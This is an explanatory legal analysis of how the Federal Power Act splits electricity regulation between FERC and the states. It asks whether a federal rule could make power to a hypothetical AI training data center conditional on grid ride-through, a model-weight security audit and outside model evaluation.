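# Federal and State Authority over Electricity and the Limits on National Conditions for AI Data Centers

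## How electricity reaches a data center and who regulates each step

In the United States, the federal government and the states divide the regulation of electricity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent federal agency, regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, which are sales to a buyer who will resell the power. State commissions regulate retail sales, in which a utility sells power to the customer who uses it. State and local governments decide where power plants and most other buildings may be built. The division comes from the Federal Power Act, which Congress extended to electric utilities in 1935.

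Data centers have strained the division of authority between federal and state regulators. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt 2026), an introduction written for Congress, cites an Energy Department study that estimated that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 4.7% of the US total, and projected a share of 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030. Training frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, requires a large and steady supply of power, so electricity looks like a convenient place for a national government to attach safety conditions. Whether it could do so depends on who controls each step between the generator and the meter, and federal regulators control fewer of those steps than their role in wholesale markets might suggest.

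### From the power plant to the meter

This section uses the example of a hypothetical campus that trains frontier models and draws 500 megawatts (MW). It buys its power from an investor-owned utility, a private company with shareholders, and connects to the grid at 230 kilovolts (kV). It is in the region of PJM, the largest US grid operator, which covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. At full power all year, the campus would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours, a little over 2% of what all US data centers used in 2024.

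Electricity starts at a power plant, and states mostly decide whether that plant can be built. FERC has no authority over the construction or maintenance of generating plants, as its *Commission's Responsibilities* explains, although it does have jurisdiction over hydropower. Some other plants need federal approval in addition to the state's. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Army Corps of Engineers among the agencies that may have to issue a permit.

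The plant's owner then sells the output. In PJM, generators bid against one another in auctions, and the buyers are mainly utilities and other suppliers that resell the power to homes, factories and data centers. These are wholesale sales, which FERC regulates largely by approving the market's rules. Competition under those rules sets most of the prices.

High-voltage lines carry the power from there. Utilities own most of the lines, and PJM operates them as one system, balancing generation and demand from moment to moment. PJM is not a government agency, but it needs FERC's acceptance to change its tariff, the filed document that sets its rates and terms of service. The utility normally buys transmission service on the campus's behalf. FERC sets the transmission rate, which generally passes straight through into the retail bill. States grant permission to build new lines, though FERC holds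 conditional backstop authority over certain interstate lines, as Womble's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections* notes.

Most customers connect to low-voltage distribution lines, which state or local authorities regulate. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (Dhakal, Chamana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest campuses usually connect at transmission voltage through their own substations. The hypothetical campus does the same. Transformers at the substation step the voltage down to a level the buildings can use. Jurisdiction is awkward here because the connection joins a retail customer, whom the state regulates, to equipment that carries interstate power, which FERC regulates. In June 2026 FERC claimed exclusive authority over how transmission providers study service for such customers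 but declined to settle its jurisdiction over the rest of the connection, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development*.

The utility sells power to the campus at the meter in a retail sale. The state commission approves the price and oversees the terms of service. The price covers the cost of generation, transmission and distribution, plus any other charges the commission allows. The county or city usually decides whether the land can be used for a data center. NASEO, the association of state energy officials, says local governments in many states are responsible for siting, permitting and environmental impact regulation.

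The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards and enforces them under FERC's oversight. It does not sell electricity or set prices. Resources for the Future's *FERC 101* lists frequency and voltage levels, transmission planning, cybersecurity and emergency preparedness among the subjects the standards cover. The standards have traditionally applied to the companies that run the grid and the power plants. In July 2026, FERC directed NERC to develop standards for the risks that data centers and other "computational loads" bring.

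The campus could instead sign a power purchase agreement with a particular plant, but the plant would still deliver its output to the grid, and the campus would draw its power from the grid in a separate transaction. It could also take power directly from a plant on its own side of the meter. According to an industry database cited by Lawson and colleagues, a quarter of planned data center capacity was meant to be powered this way, though only about 2% of the announced on-site generation was running by mid-2026. Buying from the local utility remains the most common arrangement and the one in which the state has the largest role.

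### Vertically integrated utilities and competitive markets

The chain just described includes a wholesale market, but much of the country works differently. In the early 1900s, states began granting utilities monopoly franchises. Each utility had the sole right to sell electricity in its territory, and in return it had to serve everyone there at rates that a state regulator approved. Most of these utilities were vertically integrated, meaning they owned the power plants, the transmission lines and the local wires. Late in the 20th century, changes in state and federal policy opened generation to competition in many regions, while monopoly utilities kept transmission and distribution.

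In the Southeast and large parts of the West, no regional grid operator like PJM runs the system. A utility there may generate power in its own plant and deliver it over its own lines to its own customer. Because this involves no wholesale sale, FERC lacks one of its two main sources of authority over the supply, and the state commission has a say in both the plant and the price. FERC still regulates interstate transmission in those regions and any power the utility buys for resale.

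The two models can overlap. Dominion Energy serves the world's largest cluster of data centers, in Virginia. It owns both power plants and wires under state regulation, but it also belongs to PJM. ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of Texas, runs a competitive market, but its system exchanges almost no power with its neighbors and is outside FERC's authority over rates. A federal condition on wholesale markets would therefore affect a data center in Pennsylvania much more than one in Georgia, and would hardly affect one near Dallas.

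### What a developer needs before power flows

A developer has to collect several approvals, and different people can withhold each one.

| What the developer needs | Who decides | Why they might refuse or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Utility service agreement | The utility, on terms the state commission oversees | The developer will not meet the terms or post the money; the system lacks capacity |
| System studies | The utility and PJM | The developer's data are incomplete; the studies show a reliability problem |
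| Grid upgrades | The transmission owner, with state approval for most new lines | The state rejects a route; construction runs late |
| Land-use approval | The county or city | Zoning, local opposition |
| Environmental permits, for example for backup generators | Usually a state agency, sometimes under delegated federal authority | Emissions limits; a state moratorium |

The studies are the step at which PJM and FERC come closest to dealing with the individual customer. Before the utility promises 500 MW, it has to find out how that load would affect its network. Engineers model whether any line or transformer would overload, how much current would flow during a fault, and whether voltage and frequency would stabilize after a disturbance. *Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities* (Zahedi, Anilkumar and Zamani, 2026) compares the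 rules of eleven utilities and grid operators. Their thresholds for a "large load" ranged from 10 MW to 75 MW, so the hypothetical campus would qualify under all of them.

Planners worry most about the few hours each year when demand peaks. If the studies find a risk in those hours, the campus waits until someone builds what is needed to remove it, or takes its power in stages. In PJM the study process lasts about two years. On November 16, 2026, PJM (2026) announced a plan to cut that to one year by studying new plants and large customers together, and asked FERC to rule within 120 days. The plan would also show states and utilities which upgrades each data center requires, so that they can bill the data center for them. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, had warned PJM's board in October that a combined process could lead to longer delays, according to The Business Times' *Biggest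 US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*.

Refusing service outright is harder for a utility than the table may suggest. Utilities must serve the customers in their territories, an obligation that the law firm Pillsbury counts among the matters the Federal Power Act leaves to the states. A utility can make a developer wait for a transformer, but it would have much more trouble turning away a paying customer because it disliked the customer's business, unless state law or the commission gave it grounds. State governments have more freedom to delay projects. In July 2026, New York did so without restricting the electricity supply, by pausing its environmental permits for new hyperscale (very large) data centers for up to a year.

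FERC does not appear in the table. It approves the rules for PJM's studies and the rates for the resulting service, but it does not decide whether a particular data center may connect.

### Three kinds of duty

A government could impose quite different safety duties on a data center. A grid-reliability duty keeps the power system stable, a site-security duty protects the data center's buildings, networks or stored model weights from intrusion or theft, and an AI-safety duty concerns the models themselves.

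The standard example of a grid-reliability duty is voltage ride-through, which means staying connected during brief voltage dips. When lightning or a fallen branch causes a fault on a transmission line, voltage dips nearby for a fraction of a second. A data center with sensitive protection may respond by disconnecting from the grid and starting its own generators. This protects the data center but harms other grid users, because power plants are suddenly producing more than is being used, and voltage and frequency jump. In July 2024, a fault on a single 230 kV line caused about 1,500 MW of data center load to disconnect in this way. On July 22, 2026, nearly 3,900 MW disconnected after what PJM (2026) calls a routine disturbance, the equivalent of almost eight of the hypothetical campuses. Operators kept the system under control, but it was the largest such transfer in PJM's history.

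A ride-through requirement obliges a data center to stay connected during voltage dips of a specified depth and length. According to Zahedi and colleagues, Dominion's requirement follows from how the utility clears faults. Its breakers open and then reclose automatically to test whether the fault is gone, and a large customer must stay connected through at least six such attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each.

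An example of a site-security duty is an audit of how well a developer guards its model weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the file of weights can run the model without paying to train it. An auditor might test whether an outsider, or an employee with the wrong permissions, could get the file out of the building. An example of an AI-safety duty is a requirement that outside evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, before the developer releases it.

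Who gets hurt when a developer fails depends on the kind of failure. If the campus cannot ride through a voltage dip, its neighbors on the grid bear the consequences. If someone steals the model's weights, or the model turns out to be dangerous, the harm may be much greater, but the campus still draws the same 500 MW and the grid is unaffected. Security and reliability overlap in one case. An intruder who could switch the whole campus on and off would threaten the power system, so an audit of the controls that govern its demand would serve both purposes. An audit of how the weights are protected is harder to describe as a reliability measure. Reliability standards already cover cybersecurity, but that does not help much because they exist to protect the operation of the grid, not a customer's files.

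In electricity law, "safety" mostly means physical safety, such as equipment that does not electrocute workers and dams that do not fail. According to FERC, states regulate and enforce the safety of operating electricity projects within their borders, except for hydropower projects. If a federal official proposed to make data centers' power depend on "safety," the word could mean protection from electrical hazards, which states largely regulate; the stability of the grid, which FERC and NERC oversee; or the behavior of an AI model, which neither FERC nor NERC was set up to judge.

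### The hypothetical rule

To see how the law treats each kind of duty, suppose that the federal government proposed a rule for the 500 MW campus. Both the campus and the rule are fictional. Under the rule, no power may flow until the developer

- (a) proves that the campus can ride through voltage dips,
- (b) passes an audit of the security of its model weights, and
- (c) submits its models to outside evaluation.

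Part (a) closely resembles a real proposal. On the same day as its plan for faster studies, PJM asked FERC to approve thresholds through which data centers must stay connected. Parts (b) and (c) use the same sanction for purposes that have little to do with delivering electricity.

All three parts raise the practical question of who would withhold the power. The utility, not PJM, operates the equipment that connects the campus. PJM told Reuters that it lacks the authority to curtail individual sites and would have to rely on utilities and state governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. PJM nonetheless proposed cutting power to new data centers without matching generation before other customers, but FERC rejected the plan. In its order of October 9, 2026, the agency found that the plan would intrude on state jurisdiction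 over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large customers, T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* reports. FERC did let PJM keep a registry of customers of 50 MW or more. FERC commissioner David Rosner thought that data centers without critical functions should lose power first in an emergency, but he wanted state regulators to write that rule, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

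PJM's scheme addressed power shortages, which are much closer to FERC's ordinary work than model weights are. A federal rule that withheld power from the campus would have to act on the utility's retail service, on the transmission service the utility buys for the campus, or on the developer directly. The hypothetical does not specify which of these the rule would act on or which federal body would issue it.

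## Where the Federal Power Act draws the line between federal and state authority

FERC is the obvious candidate to issue the hypothetical rule because it oversees more of the path between the power plant and the campus than any other federal agency. But it can regulate only what Congress has assigned to it, mostly in the Federal Power Act. The Act's line between federal and state authority goes back to a dispute between two New England power companies.

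### The Attleboro gap

In 1917 the Narragansett Electric Lighting Company, which ran a power plant in Providence, Rhode Island, agreed to supply the Attleboro Steam & Electric Company in Massachusetts for twenty years at a set rate. The power changed hands at the state line. Attleboro dismantled its own plant and resold the Rhode Island power to its customers. The cost of generating electricity later rose. In 1924 Rhode Island's utilities commission found that Narragansett was supplying Attleboro at a loss, and it put a higher rate into effect to protect Narragansett's more than 70,000 other customers.

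The Attleboro company challenged the increase and won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Company* (1927). The Court drew on two earlier natural gas cases. In one, it had let New York regulate what a pipeline company charged households in a city, even though the gas came from Pennsylvania, because supplying local consumers was a local business. In the other, it had stopped Missouri from regulating the price an interstate supplier charged for bulk gas sold to companies that would resell it. The Attleboro sale resembled the bulk gas sale, so Rhode Island's order unconstitutionally placed a "direct burden" on interstate commerce.

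The Court held that only Congress could regulate the sale, even though Attleboro took only about one thirty-fifth of Narragansett's output and Rhode Island was protecting its own residents. It reasoned that if Rhode Island could raise the rate to benefit its consumers, Massachusetts could lower it to benefit its own. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented because he thought the business was essentially local and, since Congress had passed no law on the subject, he saw no reason to stop a state from preventing unfair differences in price.

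Congress still had not passed such a law, so after the decision nobody could regulate the price of wholesale sales across state lines, which lawyers call the Attleboro gap. Congress filled the gap in 1935 by giving the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales. It kept the gas cases' distinction between selling in bulk for resale and selling to the people who use the product.

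### What section 201 grants and withholds

Section 201 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Declaration of policy; application of subchapter*, draws the line between federal and state authority. Section 201(b)(1) gives FERC jurisdiction over interstate transmission and interstate wholesale sales of electricity, along with the facilities used for them. A sale is wholesale if the buyer resells the electricity, regardless of the amount. A small town that buys 5 MW to resell to its residents is therefore a wholesale customer, while a data center that buys 500 MW for its own use is a retail customer.

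The same paragraph denies FERC authority over "any other sale of electric energy," which in practice means retail sales. Unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise, FERC also has no jurisdiction over facilities for generation, for local distribution, or for transmission within a single state, or over facilities that transmit electricity "consumed wholly by the transmitter." The hypothetical campus owns a substation and the wiring behind it, and uses all the power they carry. Its lawyers would have a good argument that this equipment is outside FERC's ordinary jurisdiction, even though it operates at the same voltage as the utility's transmission line.

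Courts have enforced the Act's reservation of local distribution to the states. Detroit Edison, a Michigan utility, objected when FERC accepted a tariff that let retail customers take distribution service under federal terms. The D.C. Circuit (2003), a federal appeals court, agreed that FERC had exceeded its jurisdiction. A small data center on a distribution line could rely on that decision. It would help the hypothetical campus less, because the campus connects at 230 kV, and FERC's authority over such connections is a separate dispute.

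### Sections 205 and 206

Section 201 defines FERC's jurisdiction. Sections 205 and 206 contain most of the powers it uses within that jurisdiction, and they differ in who starts the process and who has to prove what.

Under section 205, every public utility must file its rates with FERC, along with the rules and contracts that affect them. The rates and rules must be "just and reasonable," and the utility may not unduly favor or disadvantage any customer. A utility that wants to change its terms normally gives 60 days' notice. FERC can suspend the change for up to five months while it holds a hearing, and the utility must prove that any rate increase is just and reasonable. If the commissioners split two to two and the 60 days run out, the law treats the change as accepted so that opponents can challenge it in court.

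Section 206, titled *Power of Commission to fix rates and charges* in the U.S. Code, lets FERC act on its own initiative or on a complaint. FERC may replace an existing rate, or a practice affecting it, only if it finds after a hearing that the rate or practice is unjust, unreasonable, unduly discriminatory or preferential. The replacement must be just and reasonable. FERC or the complainant bears the burden of proof.

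The difference would matter a great deal to an official who wanted to make electricity service conditional on AI safety measures. If PJM proposed a condition, FERC could review it under section 205 and accept it if it met the statute's standard. If no utility or grid operator proposed one, FERC would first bear the burden of proving that the existing tariff was unlawful without it. To require outside evaluation of models, for example, FERC would have to show that a tariff is unjust or unreasonable because it allows service to a developer whose models no outside party has evaluated. Whether it could do so would depend on how broadly "just and reasonable" can be read.

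Both sections also apply to "any public utility," which the Act defines as a person who owns or operates facilities under FERC's jurisdiction. That definition covers utilities with interstate transmission lines and PJM, which operates the lines, but not a customer that only consumes power. FERC can use these sections to make PJM or the local utility change its terms of service, which will affect the developer. It cannot use them to order the developer to hand over a model or open its servers to an auditor. If the developer owned a power plant and sold some of the output at wholesale, it could become a public utility, but FERC's rate powers would then apply to those sales and not to the models the developer trained with the rest of the power.

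### A bright line, drawn differently for sales and for transmission

The city of Colton, California, bought all its power from Southern California Edison. It used some for municipal purposes and resold most to thousands of homes and businesses. Edison served only customers in California, and the state commission had regulated the price of the Colton sale for years. In 1958 the city asked the Federal Power Commission to regulate the price instead, pointing out that part of the power came from other states.

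In *FPC v. Southern California Edison Co.* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed an appeals court that had sided with the state. The argument for state authority relied on section 201(a), which declares that federal regulation should extend only to matters "not subject to regulation by the States." On that reading, federal authority would cover a sale only if the Constitution barred the state from regulating it, which a court would have to decide case by case. The Court rejected this reading, concluding that Congress had drawn a clear line to avoid weighing local and national interests sale by sale. An interstate wholesale sale fell on the federal side of that line even if both parties were in the same state.

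A clear line also protects the states. A sale to a data center for its own use remains under state authority even if the rest of the country cares what the data center does, just as a sale to a city for resale remains under federal authority even if it looks local.

Transmission works differently, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *New York v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2002). By the 1990s independent power companies wanted to compete with established utilities but had to use the utilities' lines to reach customers. A utility could refuse to carry a competitor's power or offer the competitor worse terms. A 1992 law let FERC order access in individual cases, which it did twelve times before concluding that the method was too slow and expensive. In 1996 it issued Order No. 888, which required utilities to offer transmission to others on the same terms they applied to themselves.

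The order covered retail customers whose utilities had "unbundled" their service, meaning that they charged separately for electricity and for its delivery. If a utility unbundled its retail service, by choice or because the state required it, FERC's tariff would govern the transmission. If customers still paid a single price for both, FERC left the transmission to the states. New York and other states argued that FERC had overstepped because retail transactions were theirs to regulate. Enron's power marketing company argued that FERC should have gone further.

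FERC won on both points. The Court noted that Congress had limited federal authority over *sales* to the wholesale market but had put no such limit on *transmission*. FERC could therefore regulate interstate transmission that ended at a retail customer's meter, while the state kept its authority over the sale of the power. The justices were unanimous on this point but divided over Enron's complaint. The majority held that FERC had been free to leave bundled service alone. FERC had put off the question of its authority over the transmission within a bundled sale because it would raise difficult jurisdictional issues, but it had not disclaimed that authority.

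For the hypothetical campus, this makes transmission a more promising route than the sale of power. If the campus buys electricity and delivery separately, as large customers can in states with retail competition, a federal tariff already governs part of its service. If it buys them as a bundle, the state regulates the bundle, and FERC would have to claim a power that it chose not to use in 1996. *New York v. FERC* also shows that FERC can act across an entire industry. The appeals court had accepted Order No. 888 without separate findings against each utility because FERC had identified a systemic problem. That problem was discrimination in access to transmission, which is very different from the problem of untested AI models.

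### The two-part test in *EPSA*

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), or *EPSA*. It concerned demand response, in which the operator of a wholesale market pays customers to use less electricity when supplies are tight.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained the economics with four imaginary power plants that offer electricity at $10, $20, $30 and $40 a unit. The operator accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the price of the last offer it accepts. In the morning three plants are enough, and all three receive $30. On a hot afternoon the operator needs the fourth, and all four receive $40. If factories and shops will cut their use enough to keep the fourth plant switched off, paying them to do so can cost less than paying $40 for every unit.

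In Order No. 745, FERC required market operators to pay for these reductions at the same price as generation, provided that the payments would save wholesale buyers money. An association of power suppliers sued, arguing that FERC was really regulating retail customers. The D.C. Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision by six votes to two. The majority upheld FERC's authority because the order met two conditions:

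1. The practice that FERC regulated directly affected wholesale rates.
2. FERC did not regulate retail sales.

The first condition limits which practices count as "affecting" a wholesale rate. FERC may correct any such practice, but the prices of steel, fuel and labor all affect what generators charge, and almost anything in the economy can affect how much electricity people use. The Court did not believe Congress had meant to give FERC authority over all of these, so it required the effect to be direct. Demand response easily met this condition because market operators accept an offer to cut consumption only if it lowers the wholesale price.

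The second condition applies no matter how strongly a regulation affects wholesale rates. Kagan imagined a regulation that forced every consumer to buy a certain amount of electricity at retail. It would determine how much power utilities had to buy at wholesale, and so would change the wholesale price. FERC still could not issue it, because it would set the terms of a retail sale.

Demand response also changes how much electricity retail customers buy, and the challengers argued that this should invalidate FERC's rule. If a factory pays $10 for a unit of power and gives up a $5 payment by using it, they said, its effective price is $15, so FERC has raised the retail price. The majority answered that a rate is the amount a customer actually pays. An airline that offers passengers $300 to give up their seats on a full flight has not raised the fares of those who stay on board. Justice Antonin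 Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, accepted the effective-price argument in dissent.

The majority focused on where FERC had acted and why. Customers made their offers in the wholesale market, the operator accepted them there, and wholesale buyers paid for them. FERC had justified the order entirely by the benefits to that market, and the states continued to set retail rates. Anything FERC does to wholesale prices will eventually reach retail customers, and the Court found that acceptable. FERC would be regulating a retail sale if it told a utility how much power it may sell to a data center, but not if a FERC rule raised wholesale prices and the data center used less power as a result.

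Order No. 745 also let each state keep its retail customers out of the program. Kagan called this the "finishing blow" to the challengers' case, but she had already rejected their arguments by then, so the opt-out is better read as extra support than as a third condition. It still suggests that a federal program that affects retail customers will be easier to defend if states can opt out, although an AI safety rule with an opt-out would no longer be national.

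In 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, which weakened many older rulings in agencies' favor. *EPSA* avoids this problem because the majority thought FERC's authority was clear without such deference.

### The limit on the states

Three months later the Court enforced the line against a state. Around 2009 Maryland's regulators had begun to worry that too few power plants were being built in the state. PJM runs a capacity auction, which pays plant owners for committing to have generation available three years later, and Maryland thought the prices were too uncertain to attract builders. It asked FERC to extend a price guarantee for new plants from three years to ten. FERC refused because the longer guarantee would favor new plants over existing ones.

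Maryland then chose CPV to build a gas-fired plant and ordered the state's utilities to sign a 20-year contract with it. CPV would sell its capacity in PJM's auction like other generators, but the contract fixed the price it ultimately received. Suppose the contract price was $100. If the auction price was $70, the utilities paid CPV the $30 difference, and if it was $120, CPV paid the utilities $20. The utilities passed these costs or savings on to Maryland consumers through their bills.

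In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing, LLC* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law preempted, or displaced, a Maryland program to encourage new power plants. FERC had approved an auction to set the price of the interstate wholesale sales involved, and Maryland had substituted its own price. States have authority over generation, and Maryland could legitimately encourage new plants, but not by adjusting an interstate wholesale rate.

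The Court ruled narrowly. It objected to Maryland's program only because the payments depended on CPV's capacity clearing the auction, and it left open whether states could use tax incentives, land grants, direct subsidies or state-owned plants. A state could easily impose safety conditions on data centers without conflicting with *Hughes*. For example, it could write the conditions into the terms of retail service without changing what any generator receives in PJM's markets.

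Maryland had a good purpose but used a power that belonged to FERC. FERC would likewise exceed its authority if it tried to make AI safer by regulating retail sales, which the Act leaves to the states.

### Where FERC's rate powers do not reach

FERC regulates wholesale electricity sales and transmission, with two exceptions, one based on geography and the other on who owns the utility.

The geographical exception follows from the words "interstate commerce." Under section 201(c), electricity moves in interstate commerce if it is transmitted from one state and consumed in another. This is nearly always true on most of the US grid, because power from many states mixes in the same network and nobody can tell which plant supplied which customer. Even a sale between two companies in Virginia therefore counts as interstate. The Court observed in *New York v. FERC* that electricity stays within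 a single state only in Hawaii, in Alaska and on the grid that covers most of Texas, known as ERCOT. FERC's rate powers under sections 205 and 206 therefore do not apply to ordinary sales and transmission inside ERCOT.

ERCOT has a few links to neighboring grids. Under section 201(b)(2), a utility that FERC orders to connect with another system or carry power for it under certain provisions of the Act does not come under FERC's jurisdiction for other purposes merely by complying. A link that rests on such an order therefore does not bring the rest of the Texas grid under FERC's jurisdiction.

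Section 201(f) contains the exception for ownership, which covers the federal government, states, cities and other political subdivisions, along with their agencies and any corporation they wholly own. A municipal utility is exempt, and so is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that supplies power across much of the Southeast. Electric cooperatives, which belong to their customers, are exempt if they receive financing under the Rural Electrification Act of 1936 or sell less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year.

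The hypothetical campus alone would exceed that last figure, consuming almost 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year at full power. A small cooperative without federal financing could therefore lose its exemption by taking on this one customer. FERC would then gain authority over any interstate transmission or wholesale sales by the cooperative, but not over its retail sale to the campus.

The U.S. Code lists more than a dozen provisions that apply to these otherwise exempt bodies, including section 215, which allows mandatory reliability standards for utilities whose rates FERC cannot regulate. A voltage ride-through duty could therefore apply in Dallas or in a city with its own utility if it took the form of a reliability standard, but not if it were part of a tariff under section 205 or 206. A developer could avoid a condition in FERC's tariffs by building in one of these places, which is a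 serious weakness in any safety policy that depends on those two sections.

### The test applied to the 500 MW campus

Neither exception applies to the hypothetical campus, which buys from an investor-owned utility in PJM. The simplest version of the rule would forbid the utility to sell the campus electricity until the developer had met the requirements for ride-through, the weights audit and outside evaluation. That version fails the second part of the *EPSA* test because it sets the terms of a retail sale, as did Kagan's imaginary regulation forcing customers to buy power at retail. The subject of the requirements doesn't matter, so even the ride-through requirement, which protects the grid, would fail if FERC wrote it this way. FERC's rejection of PJM's emergency plan in October 2026 is consistent with that reading, even though the plan dealt with power shortages, which are central to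 FERC's work.

FERC might try to avoid the problem by regulating the wholesale market instead. It could bar the utility from buying power in PJM's auctions to serve a campus that had not complied. That order would concern a wholesale purchase, and its effects on the retail customer would not by themselves make it unlawful. The order would be awkward to carry out, since utilities buy power for all their customers together, but its legal problems would come mainly from the first part of the test.

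Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks does not change the price of electricity, and neither does auditing how the developer guards its weights. A lawyer for FERC could argue that such conditions still affect rates directly because they decide whether the campus runs. Adding 500 MW of demand can raise wholesale prices, and keeping it off the system can hold them down. But that effect comes from withholding the power, and it would be the same whatever condition the developer had to meet. By that argument, FERC could also require the developer to pay higher wages or use better concrete, and the Court insisted on a direct effect to keep FERC out of such matters. FERC would also struggle to justify these conditions the way it justified demand response, because that justification concerned only the wholesale market.

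The ride-through requirement is much stronger on this point. After a mass disconnection, PJM needs plants ready to restore the balance, and it pays for them to be ready through its markets. FERC could gather evidence that data centers which disconnect too easily raise those costs, and it could direct the requirement at PJM and the transmission owners without touching the utility's retail contract. The argument is respectable, though a court may or may not find the effect direct enough.

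FERC's authority over transmission does not depend on an effect on wholesale rates, so FERC could use it without meeting the first part of the test. Under *New York v. FERC*, that authority can extend to the transmission of power to a retail customer such as the campus. FERC could consider a tariff that let large customers use the transmission system only if they could ride through voltage dips. It would have more difficulty imposing conditions on model weights or model testing, because section 205 forbids undue discrimination in transmission service. Two campuses with the same electrical equipment place the same demands on a transmission line, even if only one has had its models tested.

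The *EPSA* majority also said that some regulator must have jurisdiction over every practice in the electricity markets, because Congress had passed the Act to eliminate gaps like the one *Attleboro* left. That argument does not give FERC jurisdiction over the retail sale to the campus, because a state commission already regulates that sale.

Kagan addressed a related point in a footnote. The dissent had imagined a rule that let generators sell directly to consumers and fixed the prices of generation, transmission and retail service together. She replied that neither FERC nor a state could issue such a rule alone, so the full scheme could not go ahead if either refused to do its part. The hypothetical rule for the campus has the same problem. FERC may be able to set the terms that protect the transmission system, but unless Congress changes the Act, only the state can make the retail sale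 depend on what the developer does with its models.

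## Whether connecting a large customer to the transmission grid is a federal matter

Section 201 of the Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over the interstate transmission that supplies the hypothetical campus and leaves the retail sale to the state. It does not mention connecting the campus to the grid, which requires the utility to run a line from its 230 kV system to the campus's substation and adds 500 MW of demand to the network. This omission hardly mattered for most of the Act's history, because utilities connected steel mills and car factories under rules that state commissions oversaw, and FERC did not intervene.

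Data centers have made the question urgent. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts (GW) between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). One Ohio utility forecasts enough new demand by 2032 to nearly triple its current peak. If connecting such customers is a federal matter, the federal government could attach conditions to a data center's power when it connects to the grid, without regulating the retail sale.

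### The Energy Secretary's proposal

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to claim authority over connecting large loads directly to the interstate transmission system. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025), a letter to FERC's chairman and three other commissioners, he wrote that such interconnection "falls squarely within the Commission's jurisdiction." He acknowledged that FERC had not historically exercised that jurisdiction.

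Wright acted under section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the Secretary propose rules on any function within FERC's jurisdiction. FERC must consider the proposal and take final action within reasonable time limits that the Secretary sets. Wright set a deadline of April 30, 2026. FERC does not have to adopt the proposal, according to Gibson Dunn's *Secretary of Energy Directs FERC to Initiate Rulemaking* (2025). An administration that wanted AI safety conditions could use section 403 to put them on FERC's agenda, but not to give FERC powers that Congress had withheld.

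The letter came with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step in which an agency collects comments on an idea before it drafts a rule. FERC's *Notice Extending Comment Period for Proposed ANOPR* describes the proposal as covering customers of more than 20 MW, so the campus would be 25 times the threshold. Wright proposed standard procedures and agreements for connecting these customers and suggested studying them together with power plants. He also wanted the customers to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades that the studies assigned to them. The notice put none of these ideas into effect, so it did not bring any customer above 20 MW under federal authority.

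### The case for federal jurisdiction

The legal argument for the proposal runs as follows:

1. FERC regulates interstate transmission, including transmission to some retail customers.
2. FERC already regulates how power plants connect to the transmission system, because it treats the connection as part of transmission service.
3. Connecting a large customer is also part of transmission service, so FERC can regulate that too.

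Few lawyers would dispute federal authority over transmission itself, which the Supreme Court upheld in *New York v. FERC*. But that case concerned unbundled service, in which transmission is sold separately from electricity, and the campus may buy its electricity and delivery as a bundle. The proposal's defenders can reply that FERC never gave up its claim to authority over the transmission within a bundled sale.

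The comparison with power plants is based on FERC's decisions. In a 2000 case involving Tennessee Power, FERC treated connecting a power plant as part of transmission service. Three years later, it standardized the procedures for connecting plants in Order No. 2003. It has also regulated the connection of wholesale customers, such as a city that buys power to resell to its residents. According to the law firm White & Case, the Energy Department argued that connecting large loads is likewise a critical part of open access to transmission and needs minimum federal terms.

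Power plants generally connect to sell at wholesale, and a city that resells power connects to buy at wholesale, so FERC already regulates the transactions for which they need the connection. The campus connects to buy at retail, and FERC cannot regulate retail purchases. This difference weakens the comparison but does not defeat it, because the Supreme Court refused in *New York v. FERC* to make authority over transmission depend on whether the power is sold at wholesale or retail.

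State regulators can also argue that a connection is inseparable from retail service. Before a utility starts serving a factory, it has to decide what equipment the factory needs, who will pay for it and how large a deposit to demand. State commissions have overseen these decisions for decades, and Wright concedes in his letter that FERC has not. Judges may treat this consistent practice as evidence of what the statute means.

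Defenders of federal authority would answer that section 201 reserves specific matters to the states, including retail sales and local distribution, and that a connection at 230 kV is neither. They could add that the Court upheld FERC's 1996 order requiring open access to transmission across the industry, even though FERC had never required this before. I find their argument from the statute's wording stronger than their argument from history.

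Many companies and consumer groups that commented on the proposal wanted federal rules despite these objections. FERC cites Microsoft, Constellation, the Data Center Coalition and many others as supporting clear and consistent terms. Some state bodies, including the Kansas commission and the National Conference of State Legislatures, wanted protection for customers who might otherwise pay for data centers' upgrades. The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which represents the state commissions, described in April 2026 comments what its members were already doing about large loads. That record supports the states' claim that they can manage the problem themselves.

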